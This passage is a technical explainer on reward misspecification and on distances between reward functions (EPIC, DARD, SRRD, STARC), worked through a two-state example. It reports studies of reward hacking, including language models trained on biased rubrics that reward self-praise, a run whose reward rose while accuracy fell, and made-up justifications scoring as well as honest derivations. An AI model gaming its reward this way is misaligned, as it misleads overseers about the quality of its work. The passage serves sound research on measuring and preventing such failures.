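J(π) = θ₁m₁(π) + … + θₖmₖ(π),

where mᵢ(π) is the expected discounted total of feature i under the policy π. Visit counts are the special case in which every state-action pair is a feature of its own, so that the weights are the rewards themselves.

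A policy π is optimal if no other policy π′ has a higher value, which means that the weighted sum of the differences mᵢ(π) − mᵢ(π′) is not negative for any π′. For each π′, half of the space of weights satisfies this inequality. The inequalities have no constant terms, so if two sets of weights satisfy them, their sum and positive multiples do too. The weights that make π optimal therefore form a convex cone. For example, if two designers choose different weights and π is optimal under both, it is also optimal under the average of their weights.

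Brown and Niekum credit Ng and Russell (2000) with a test that avoids comparing π with every other policy. It compares π only with taking one different action first and then following π. With ten states and four actions, this gives 30 inequalities for a deterministic policy, instead of comparisons with more than a million other policies.

In the two-state example, let r₀₁ be the reward for going from state 0 to state 1, and so on. The policy π10, which switches states at every step, is optimal exactly when

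3r₀₀ ≤ 2r₀₁ + r₁₀ and 3r₁₁ ≤ r₀₁ + 2r₁₀.

The true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) satisfies the first inequality easily, with 0 ≤ 8, but the second only narrowly, with 6 ≤ 7. If the other rewards are correct, r₀₁ can fall from 3 to 2, or r₁₀ from 2 to 1.5, before π10 stops being optimal. But smaller errors in both at once can also change the optimal policy. With r₀₁ = 2.4 and r₁₀ = 1.7, the right-hand side of the second inequality is only 5.8, and π11 becomes optimal. A separate safety margin for each weight can therefore be misleading. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) makes this point about linear programming software, whose standard sensitivity analysis varies one reward at a time and so misses the exact boundary.

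### Changing a single weight

Let w be the reward for staying in state 1 (called t in an earlier example), with the other three rewards still at 0, 3 and 2. The policy values are then 1 for π00, 5 for π10, w for π01 and 1.5 + 1.5w for π11. So π10 and π11 tie at w = 7/3, and the other two policies are never optimal.

| w in the proxy | Optimal policy under the proxy | Its proxy value | Its true value |
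|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | π10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | π10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 (the true weight) | π10 | 5 | 5 |
| 7/3 | π10, π11 and everything between them | 5 | 4.5 to 5 |
| 3 | π11 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | π11 | 16.5 | 4.5 |

Optimizing a proxy with w = 3 loses 0.5 in true value, which is 12.5% of the range of true values (1 to 5). Raising w further above the threshold doesn't change the optimal policy, and below the threshold even w = −10 loses no true value. Larger environments can have several thresholds. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) uses linear programming to show that the range of one linear parameter splits into intervals on which the optimal policy stays the same.

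Optimising a reward from the interior of the cone loses nothing under the true reward. Brown and Niekum state this for every non-constant reward in the cone, but on the boundary a policy that is worse under the true reward can tie for optimal, as happens here at w = 7/3.

The highest attainable value changes gradually with the reward weights, even where the optimal policy changes abruptly. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) restates the standard bound that if no reward changes by more than e, no optimal value changes by more than e/(1 − γ), which is 2e in this example. As w rises from just below 7/3 to just above it, the highest proxy value hardly changes, but the true value of the proxy-optimal policy drops from 5 to 4.5. Someone who monitored only the proxy value would not detect this drop.

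Xu uses such jumps to explain erratic behaviour in language models. If the reward counts only the final answer, an honest derivation and a made-up justification can receive the same reward. A tiny bonus, or noise in the reward, then determines which one is optimal. Xu also proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for randomness, makes the policy change gradually with the reward, but reduces the reward the policy obtains.

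An abrupt change of policy need not lose much true value, however. The true value of π10 is 0.5 higher than that of π11, and π11 stays in state 1 for 1.5 more discounted steps. The error in w must therefore reach 0.5/1.5 = 1/3 before the misweighted reward rates π11 as highly as π10. Optimizing a reward whose w is off by e loses at most 1.5e of true value. Small errors become dangerous when a policy can collect the misweighted feature very often, or when the policies that tie differ in something that the reward leaves out, as in Xu's example.

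*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an extreme case of the first kind. Its proxy gives a reward of M at the real goal and mistakenly gives M/20 at an instrumental goal, a state that is useful only as a step on the way. A system that tries for the real goal must spend a very long time in a common state, so its average proxy reward is low. If it stays at the instrumental goal, it receives M/20 at every step, so the best policy under the proxy never leaves.

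The proxy with w = 1 has the same optimal policy as the true reward, but it can still be hacked before training reaches that policy. Suppose training has reached π11, which has a proxy value of 3 and a true value of 4.5. The policy that always leaves state 1 and leaves state 0 with probability 0.41 has a value of about 3.04 under both rewards. Moving to it raises the proxy value slightly but lowers the true value by 1.46, more than a third of its range. A run that stopped there would end with a much lower true value than one that reached the wrong optimum under w = 3. The largest loss of true value from a change that raises the proxy value is similar for the two proxies, at just under 1.5 for w = 1 and just under 1.33 for w = 3.

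### Weight errors that have no effect

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal policy, because it only moves the reward along a ray of the cone. With a single feature, only the sign of its weight matters. In an example from *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024), the reward is c times the system's position, and the best policy is to go right for every positive c and left for every negative one. But scaling does matter when training includes an entropy bonus of fixed size, because larger weights make the bonus relatively less important.

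Errors in several weights can also cancel if together they amount to potential shaping. The earlier bonus of 5 for every arrival in state 0 made the worst policy optimal. It is a weight of 5 on a feature that should have weight 0. Adding a weight of −10 on a second irrelevant feature, which is 1 whenever the system acts from state 0, turns the bonus into shaping and restores the true ordering of policies. Correcting only the second weight, from −10 to 0, would bring the weights closer to the true ones but make the worst policy optimal again.

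### Features with zero weight

Leaving out a feature is the same as giving it a weight of zero, as when the cleaning robot's owner forgets the kitchen. The optimal policy stays the same if the weight vector, with that zero included, still lies in the cone. In the two-state example, leaving out the reward for staying in state 1 does not change the optimal policy, because w = 0 is below 7/3. Leaving out the reward for either of the two moves makes π11 optimal.

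In finite environments, the set of feature totals has corners, and the cone at a corner can be wide, so even fairly large errors in the weights can leave the optimal policy unchanged. On a set with a smooth, curved boundary, such as a disc, each boundary point is optimal for only one direction of the weights. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) studies learners that see only some of the features, and assumes such a boundary. In its two-dimensional illustration, the learner sees only one feature, so only two boundary points can look optimal to it. If the true optimum is any other point, the learner cannot recover it with any weight on that feature.

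The opposite mistake is to give weight to something irrelevant. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes a learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the true acceptability of an answer and s is a spurious feature that people's recorded preferences favoured. Suppose one answer has q = 0.9 and s = 0 and another has q = 0.6 and s = 1. The better answer gets the higher learned reward only if α is above about 0.77. In the paper's own two-point example, training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the learned reward looked predictive on the training data.

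### When omitted features make optimisation harmful

In a finite discounted environment with fixed rewards, the loss from a wrong optimum can't exceed the range of true values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a model without this limit. The world has L attributes, and a person's utility U increases with each of them. Resources are scarce, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also increases with each attribute. A robot receives a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and gradually increases it as far as possible.

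Their first theorem shows that if the state settles down, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. The robot keeps changing the state as long as it can raise the proxy by taking from an omitted attribute. This alone need not be bad, since the omitted attributes may matter little or have harmless minimums.

The main theorem gives the exact condition for harm, which is that for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any proxy and any level u, utility eventually falls to u or below, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check. Utility and resource use must be sums of separate terms for each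 attribute, and the marginal use of resources must stay above some positive number. The ratio of an attribute's marginal utility to its marginal use of resources must also never increase as the attribute grows and must tend to zero, which combines diminishing returns with rising opportunity cost.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16, and the proxy counts only the first two attributes. If the attributes in each pair stay equal and none is negative, optimising the proxy first raises utility to its maximum of 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then lowers it to 14.1 at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0). Utility rises at first because the proxy attributes start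 low and so have high sensitivity.

Without diminishing returns or rising costs, an incomplete proxy may never do harm. Suppose utility is 2s₁ + s₂, with s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0. If the proxy is s₁, a robot that wastes nothing gains one unit of s₁ for each unit of s₂ it gives up, so utility rises forever even though the proxy omits s₂. If the proxy is s₂, the robot makes the opposite trade and utility falls forever. The theorem's conditions therefore guarantee that every incomplete proxy eventually does harm, but some can also do harm when those conditions don't hold.

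Skalse and colleagues contrast Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result with hackability, which needs no assumption about returns or costs. Hackability only means that a harmful step exists, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimisation must lead to a bad outcome.

Two remedies follow from the model. If the robot can keep the omitted attributes constant, increasing a suitably chosen proxy also increases utility. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This guarantees improvement if the robot moves slowly enough between updates and does not waste resources. If it may waste them, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately. Both remedies are demanding, since the person must either protect attributes the proxy omits or know how much each attribute currently matters.

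### Experiments with wrong weights

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested wrong reward weights on small neural networks. Four of their nine proxy rewards were misweightings, which kept the right features but changed their relative importance. A fifth, which they classify differently, left out a penalty, giving it zero weight. They trained networks on each proxy, varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward.

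| Environment | Change to the weights | Did they report a fall in true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| simulated road traffic | smaller penalty for acceleration | no |
| simulated road traffic | smaller penalty for lane changes | yes, abruptly |
| COVID policy in a simulated city | smaller penalty for health costs | no |
| COVID policy in a simulated city | no penalty for political costs | yes, abruptly |
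| the Atari game Riverraid | less weight on smooth movement | no, but see below |

When the proxy reward omitted political costs, the larger network tightened social distancing earlier than the smaller one. This did well on the proxy because it kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it imposed strict rules before the public could see a reason for them.

These abrupt falls differ from the switch at w = 7/3, where the weight changes and the set of policies stays the same. Pan and colleagues kept the weights fixed and enlarged the set of policies that training could find. A weight error can therefore lie outside the cone from the start but do no damage until a network is capable enough to find the policy that is optimal under the proxy.

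For the same reason, "no" in the table does not prove that an error is harmless. In Riverraid, the true reward first rose with the proxy, then fell as training continued. Pan and colleagues also labelled traffic policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. They labelled 7 of 10 problematic for one misweighting and 9 of 12 for the other. A positive correlation between proxy and true reward did not prevent hacking either, since only one of the proxies they tested had a negative correlation.

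In more recent experiments with language models, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately adds biases to a rubric-based reward, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. When the bias favoured self-praise or certain wording, the biased reward kept rising on both datasets while the reward without the bias fell or levelled off. No hacking appeared in two other settings. The paper suggests that the favoured behaviour was too rare there for the model to discover it in the available training time, which would fit the pattern in the older experiments.

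*GRACE-DS* (2026) tests agents on data-science tasks, with a process reward that weights performance at 0.55, planning at 0.15 and code at 0.30. Prompts that told agents to maximise this reward raised it by at most 0.014 and lowered quality on hidden tests by about 0.04 to 0.05. The paper also rescored 3,360 finished runs with other weights. Rescoring shows how the ranking of existing behaviour depends on the weights, but not how agents would behave if they were trained on the new weights.

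*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which a model earned separate points for correct answers and for desirable behaviour. By step 1,302, its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The paper proposes awarding the behavioural points only when the answer is correct, arguing that new weights would merely move the problem elsewhere. One run cannot establish that claim about weights, and it is false for an exact optimiser choosing from finitely many policies, which always selects one of the most accurate policies if the weight on correctness is large enough. Finding a large enough weight requires knowing how many behavioural points a model could collect by giving up accuracy, and a more capable model may find ways to collect more.

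## Measuring the distance between rewards with EPIC and DARD

Over all policies, almost every proxy is hackable, whether it is off by a thousandth or reverses the true reward. A designer who has fitted a reward function to data therefore needs to know how far it is from the true one. The simplest distance, the length of the entry-by-entry difference between the two rewards, does not reflect how differently they rank policies. The true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) of the two-state example is 408 away from 100 times itself, although the two order all policies identically. Multiplying the true reward by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two rewards that are only 0.08 apart but rank policies in opposite orders.

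Testing a learned reward on held-out data is not enough either. Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC* that a good result shows only that the reward is accurate in situations like those in the data, but that a policy that optimises the reward will reach other situations.

A third option is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure its true return. This takes a lot of computation, and a poor result may be due to the training rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The trained policy still goes to A, so the test doesn't detect the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the worst of the three.

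### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues propose Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance that compares two reward functions directly. It first removes potential shaping from both rewards, then compares the results in a way that ignores scale.

The first step replaces each reward R by its canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ E[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ E[R(S, A, S′)].

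Lower-case letters stand for the given transition. Capital letters are random variables, with S and S′ drawn independently from a chosen distribution over states and A from a chosen distribution over actions. The second term is thus γ times the average reward for leaving s′, the third subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and the last is the same for all transitions.

To see why shaping cancels, let μ be the average potential of a random state. Shaping with Φ adds the following to the four terms:

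- γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first;
- γ²μ − γΦ(s′) to the second;
- −γμ + Φ(s) to the third;
- −γ²μ + γμ to the fourth.

These add up to zero, so a reward and all its shaped versions have the same canonical form. The argument never uses the transition probabilities.

The second step draws transitions from a "coverage distribution" and calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on them. EPIC is the Pearson distance,

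D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance D is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves ρ unchanged. If the coverage distribution is the one used for the canonical form, D also equals the sine of half the angle between the canonical rewards, with each transition weighted by its probability.

EPIC is a pseudometric, so it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality but can be zero for two different rewards. The triangle inequality is useful when the true reward is hard to query. If a stand-in lies within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most ε more than its distance from the stand-in.

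### EPIC in the two-state example

Suppose the reward depends only on the current and next state, and EPIC weights all eight combinations of state, action and next state equally. Four of these, such as those where action 1 leads to state 0, cannot happen, but EPIC needs a reward for them too.

The true reward averages 1.5 over transitions from state 0, 2 over transitions from state 1, and 1.75 overall. The canonical reward for staying in state 0 is therefore 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.75 = −1.625. The table gives the canonical forms of four rewards, with entries in the usual order, and their distances from the true reward.

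| Reward | Canonical form | Plain distance | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3, 2, 2), the true reward | (−1.625, 1.625, −0.125, 0.125) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 5, −2, 0), the true reward after shaping | (−1.625, 1.625, −0.125, 0.125) | 4.90 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 2, 1), the proxy | (−1.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.20 |
| (−1, 0, 0, −5) | (0, 0, 3, −3) | 7.94 | 0.73 |

Under the plain distance, the harmless shaped reward is almost five times as far from the true reward as the hackable proxy is, but its EPIC distance is zero. The last reward, which agrees with the true reward only on the best policy, has a large EPIC distance.

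### The regret bound

Let π_A and π_B be optimal policies for the rewards R_A and R_B. Gleave and colleagues prove that

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ).

The left side is the regret, which is the return under R_A lost by optimising R_B instead. ‖R_A‖₂ is the root mean square of R_A. K must be large enough that, for every transition and every time step, K times the transition's probability under the coverage distribution is at least its probability under either optimal policy. If the coverage distribution gives low probability to transitions that these policies often make, K is large and the bound is weak.

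The bound shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it can be very loose in practice. For the proxy in the table, K = 4 is enough and ‖R_A‖₂ is about 2.06, so the bound allows a regret of up to about 52. However, the true values of any two policies differ by at most 4, and the actual regret is zero because both rewards have the same optimal policy. The bound would be informative here only for distances below about 0.015.

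EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give one that holds in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and every policy has the same return.

### Tests against two other distances

No earlier method measured the distance between reward functions directly, so Gleave and colleagues built two baselines to compare with EPIC. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the total rewards that two functions give to the same runs. Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) searches for the scaled and shaped version of one reward that is closest to the other, then normalises the remaining distance.

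The first test used hand-written rewards for a point that moves along a line towards the origin. For two equivalent rewards, the estimated EPIC distance was below 0.001, while NPEC gave 0.58 and ERC 0.56. ERC fails because shaping lowers the return of each run by the potential of its starting state, which here varied from run to run. NPEC uses an approximate search, and computing all its distances took 31 hours. EPIC took less than two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision.

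Two different rewards can have the same optimal policy in one environment and different optimal policies in another. On a grid of nine cells, the rewards "Path" and "Cliff" have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but EPIC puts them 0.27 apart. If moves sometimes slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling into a cell with a penalty of 4.

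The main test used a maze in which a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Four methods learned the reward from artificial data: regression on reward labels, comparisons between trajectories, and two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward and a policy together on demonstrations. Gleave and colleagues then trained new policies on each learned reward with nine random seeds, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also designed a reward called "Mirage" to make the distances misleading. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

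| Reward | EPIC, random runs | EPIC, random and expert runs | True return | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

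The two learned rewards with small distances led to good policies in both mazes, and the two with large distances led to bad ones. This is encouraging, but four rewards in two well-separated groups cannot show how precisely EPIC predicts returns. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. The rewards were apparently reasonable in the states those policies visited and wrong elsewhere, so the problem appeared only when new policies were trained from scratch.

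EPIC depended less on the coverage distribution than the competing distances. It ranked the learned rewards in the same order on random runs, expert runs and a mixture of the two, and each EPIC distance varied by less than a factor of two. In contrast, the NPEC distance of the state-only AIRL reward was 96 times that of the comparison reward on random runs, but only twice as large on expert runs.

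Mirage shows the limit of this robustness. On random runs, it looks closer to the true reward than any learned reward does, because random movement rarely reaches the remote spot. The mixture reveals the error because the expert often gets round the wall and the random policy then wanders off. Someone who does not know where a reward is wrong cannot be sure the coverage includes that place.

### Transitions that cannot happen

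EPIC averages over pairs of states drawn independently, so it compares rewards on many impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. When a reward function is fitted to real data, the data contain nothing similar, so the function's value for such a transition is likely to be arbitrary.

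In the two-state example, one such value is the true reward for choosing action 1 in state 0 and landing in state 0. Changing it from 0 to a million affects no policy's value, but the changed reward function has an EPIC distance of 0.91 from the original.

Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, DARD, which uses a model of the environment to choose the next states. Its transformation is

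C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γ R(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γ R(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ now follows from s under the action A, and S″ follows from s′. Shaping still cancels, and the last step is again the Pearson distance. In the two-state example, with coverage restricted to transitions that can happen, the distance between the proxy and the true reward is again 0.20 and the million has no effect.

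The last term can still involve impossible transitions, because S″ may not be able to follow S′. For example, consider a system that moves one step at a time along a line. For the move from 5 to 6, S′ may be 4 and S″ may be 7, so DARD uses the reward for a jump from 4 to 7. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such transitions are much closer to real ones than those EPIC uses.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" compares EPIC and DARD in Bouncing Balls, where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. One hand-made reward equals the shaped true reward on possible transitions and is random noise on all others. The table gives distances from the true reward, measured on runs with random actions.

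| Environment | Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | noise on impossible transitions | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls | regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls | comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher | noise on impossible transitions | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Reacher | regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Reacher | comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

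In Reacher, EPIC puts the comparison reward closer to the true reward than the regression reward, even though training on the comparison reward gave less than half the return. DARD ranks the two correctly, but by a small margin. When Wulfe and colleagues trained the regression reward on impossible transitions too, EPIC's distances fell to 0.014 and 0.027, which supports their explanation. The Bouncing Balls test favours DARD somewhat, because the researchers chose input features they expected to behave badly on impossible transitions.

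A learned model of the environment gave almost the same distances on random runs as the supplied model. DARD works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robotics with very short time steps and smoothly changing rewards. The differences it compares are then so small that noise in the learned reward can obscure them.

### Sparse data

Both distances also need rewards for transitions that could happen but are missing from the data, which is a serious problem if only recorded rewards are available. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but a system that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of these transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that EPIC's usual estimate then gets the averages wrong, because it adds up the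 recorded rewards but divides by the number a complete sample would contain. As a result, shaping no longer cancels.

One simulation used eight states with a reward of 1 everywhere, shaped by random potentials. The correct canonical reward is 0 for every potential. EPIC's estimate was always correct with complete data. The standard deviation of its estimates was 2.84 when about a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

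Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) takes its averages over successors that appear in the data. It keeps DARD's two averages for leaving s and s′, but compares them with an average over the whole sample, as EPIC does. Some shaping then remains, and four further terms cancel it:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

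S₁ and S₂ are the successors of s′ and s, S₃ is the set of all starting states in the sample, and S₄, S₅ and S₆ are the successors of S₃, S₁ and S₂. Only the last two terms pair states that need not follow each other. Some data usually exists for those terms too, because S₁ is a subset of S₄, and S₂, which excludes terminal states, is a subset of S₃.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper bounds on the shaping that remains when data is missing, relative to the largest possible canonical reward. The bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest reward. The proof assumes that transitions to natural successors are almost never missing. The measure also divides by the number of terms in the canonical form, so having eight terms instead of four by itself halves SRRD's bound.

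The experiments are stronger evidence. On 20 by 20 grids, SRRD's distance between two equivalent rewards, which should be zero, approached zero with less data than DARD's or EPIC's. When the system could move only to neighbouring cells, EPIC did barely better than a comparison that ignored shaping.

A second experiment used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories, by finding the most similar rewards among labelled examples. It covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. For example, with the StarCraft game score as the reward, the accuracies were 76.5% for SRRD, 69.5% for DARD and 67.4% for EPIC. These results show that SRRD is better at telling agents apart, but not that it better predicts how much true return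 an agent would lose by optimizing a learned reward.

### The criticisms in *STARC*

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound compares the loss with the wrong quantity. They extend the bound from optimal policies to any two policies, but the permitted loss still grows with the size of the reward. A designer cares about the loss as a share of the range of achievable returns, from the worst policy to the best. This range can be tiny even when the reward is huge, and they prove that no bound relative to the range holds for EPIC in any environment.

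For example, if a reward of one million on an impossible transition is added to both the true reward and its negative, the million dominates both canonical forms, and their EPIC distance is only about 0.000003. The two rewards still order all policies in opposite ways, so optimising the second instead of the first loses the full difference of 4 between the best and worst policies' returns. EPIC's regret bound still holds only because it scales with the size of the reward, which is now about 350,000.

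EPIC can also err in the opposite direction, giving a positive distance for two rewards that order all policies alike, because it removes shaping but not S′-redistribution. For example, the earlier pair from Skalse and Abate, which swaps rewards of 1 and 0.5 between the two results of one action, has an EPIC distance of 0.40 when all eight transitions are weighted equally and γ = 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance can be positive even if the two rewards order policies alike under all transition probabilities.

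They first criticize DARD's last term, which depends on both s and s′ in a way that shaping cannot. The transformed reward is therefore not, in general, a shaped version of the original, and it is unclear whether it orders policies the same way. Applying the transformation twice can also give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues prove no regret bound, so a small DARD distance carries no proven guarantee of low regret.

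Skalse and colleagues also construct a counterexample with three states in a cycle, where both actions lead to the next state. Its two rewards are 0 on every possible transition. On the impossible ones, the first reward gives 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and the second does the reverse. Every policy has value 0 under both rewards, but the DARD distance between them is 0.998 when γ = 0.9 and all 18 transitions are weighted equally.

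This result depends on including impossible transitions in the coverage distribution, as the definition of DARD in *STARC* does. Wulfe and colleagues instead sampled transitions from actual runs. With their sampling, every transformed reward in the cycle would be 0, so the correlation would be undefined. The counterexample is less damaging to DARD as they used it, though the jump from 4 to 7 shows that impossible transitions can still enter the calculation through the last term.

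### The case for ignoring the dynamics

*STARC* replaces EPIC and DARD with a family of distances that depend on the transition probabilities and bound the worst-case loss from above and below. But EPIC deliberately ignores the transition probabilities, because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment, and the rewards for it then matter. Wulfe and colleagues accept that, without further knowledge of the environment, it can be reasonable to treat two rewards as different even if they differ only on such transitions. They intend DARD for physical settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change much.

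In the earlier example of S′-redistribution, two rewards were equivalent only while an action succeeded with probability 0.8. A distance that depends on these dynamics should be zero between them. If wear on a robot's gripper later lowered that probability, the rewards would no longer be equivalent, so a designer might have wanted a warning that the equivalence could fail.

Skalse and colleagues reply that one can use the transition probabilities of the environment where the system will run, and that for some of their distances, samples from that environment are enough. This works for a known change, such as a planned move to a new building. It does not help with unforeseen changes, for which a distance that covers all possible dynamics is better, provided that the reward's values on unfamiliar transitions are meaningful.

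## STARC: distances that bound the worst-case loss

EPIC can assign a near-zero distance to two rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders, and a positive distance to two rewards that rank them identically. Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances built by Skalse and colleagues, avoids both errors. Each STARC distance removes differences between the rewards that don't affect how they rank policies, fixes the scale, and then measures how far apart the results are.

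### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

The first step, canonicalisation, replaces a reward R with a representative c(R) that differs from R only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The map c must be linear, and two rewards must get the same representative exactly when they differ only by these two transformations. EPIC and DARD don't meet this definition because they remove only shaping.

One choice of c is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). It starts from any fixed policy π. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the system follows π under the reward R. Then

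c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the next states S′ that action a can produce. This is R shaped with V as its potential and then averaged over next states, so rewards on impossible transitions have no effect. If someone has already shaped R with a potential Φ, the first term contains an extra γΦ(S′) − Φ(s). But the shaping has also lowered V(s) by Φ(s), which adds Φ(s) − γΦ(S′), and the two cancel.

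Each number in the result is the return the system gains or loses by taking action a once and then following π, instead of following π from the start. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the advantage of the action. In the two-state example, if π chooses both actions with equal probability, then under the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2), V is 3.25 in state 0 and 3.75 in state 1. Moving from state 0 to state 1 therefore has an advantage of 3 − 3.25 + 0.5 × 3.75 = 1.625. The policy π doesn't have to be good, and Skalse and colleagues even allow V to come from a different environment that makes it easy to calculate.

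A second choice is the minimal canonicalisation, which picks the smallest of all the rewards that shaping and redistribution can make from R. Under the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), there is exactly one smallest reward. This version gives tighter bounds on the loss, but Skalse and colleagues recommend it for theory rather than practice because it takes a lot of computation.

The second step divides c(R) by its size, which removes the effect of positive scaling. The size can be the L2 norm, the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values), the largest entry, or the difference between the highest and lowest policy values under R. If R is trivial, c(R) is zero and this step leaves it unchanged. The third step measures the distance between the two rescaled rewards, using any norm or a measure that stays within constant factors of a norm.

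### The angle between two rewards

A reward affects the policy ordering only through its direction along the polytope of visit counts. Shaping terms are at right angles to the polytope, so the minimal L2 canonicalisation is an orthogonal projection. It drops the part of the reward that gives every policy the same value and keeps the part parallel to the polytope. Dividing by length leaves only a direction, so the distance between two rewards depends only on the angle between their projections. Other canonicalisations are oblique projections, which distort the angles, but only within fixed limits.

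Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use this minimal version and take half the L2 distance at the end. For non-trivial rewards at an angle θ, the result is sin(θ/2), which runs from 0 for the same ordering to 1 for opposite orderings. They describe rewards at right angles as about 0.5 apart, but their formula gives 0.71 for that case and 0.5 for the distance between a trivial reward and a non-trivial one.

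In the two-state example, the calculation for the true reward and the proxy goes as follows, with the entries in the usual order.

| Step | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| original reward | (0, 3, 2, 2) | (0, 3, 2, 1) |
| potential that makes it smallest | (3.6, 3.4) | (3.2, 2.8) |
| minimal canonical form | (−1.8, 1.1, 0.4, 0.3) | (−1.6, 1.2, 0.8, −0.4) |
| length | 2.17 | 2.19 |
| after division by length | (−0.83, 0.51, 0.18, 0.14) | (−0.73, 0.55, 0.37, −0.18) |

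The inner product of the last two vectors is 0.926, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The angle is about 22°, and the distance is 0.19. With VAL and the random policy, the distance is 0.20. This matches the EPIC distance because VAL gives the same four numbers here as EPIC's canonical form does on the possible transitions.

EPIC and STARC give different distances when impossible transitions matter. The true reward and its negative, each with a million added on an impossible transition, are almost identical under EPIC but have a STARC distance of 1. The two rewards that swap 1 and 0.5 between the results of one action have a STARC distance of 0, compared with 0.40 under EPIC.

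### Bounds from above and below

Any STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when the rewards order all policies the same way. Two non-trivial rewards are therefore unhackable over the set of all policies exactly when their distance is zero.

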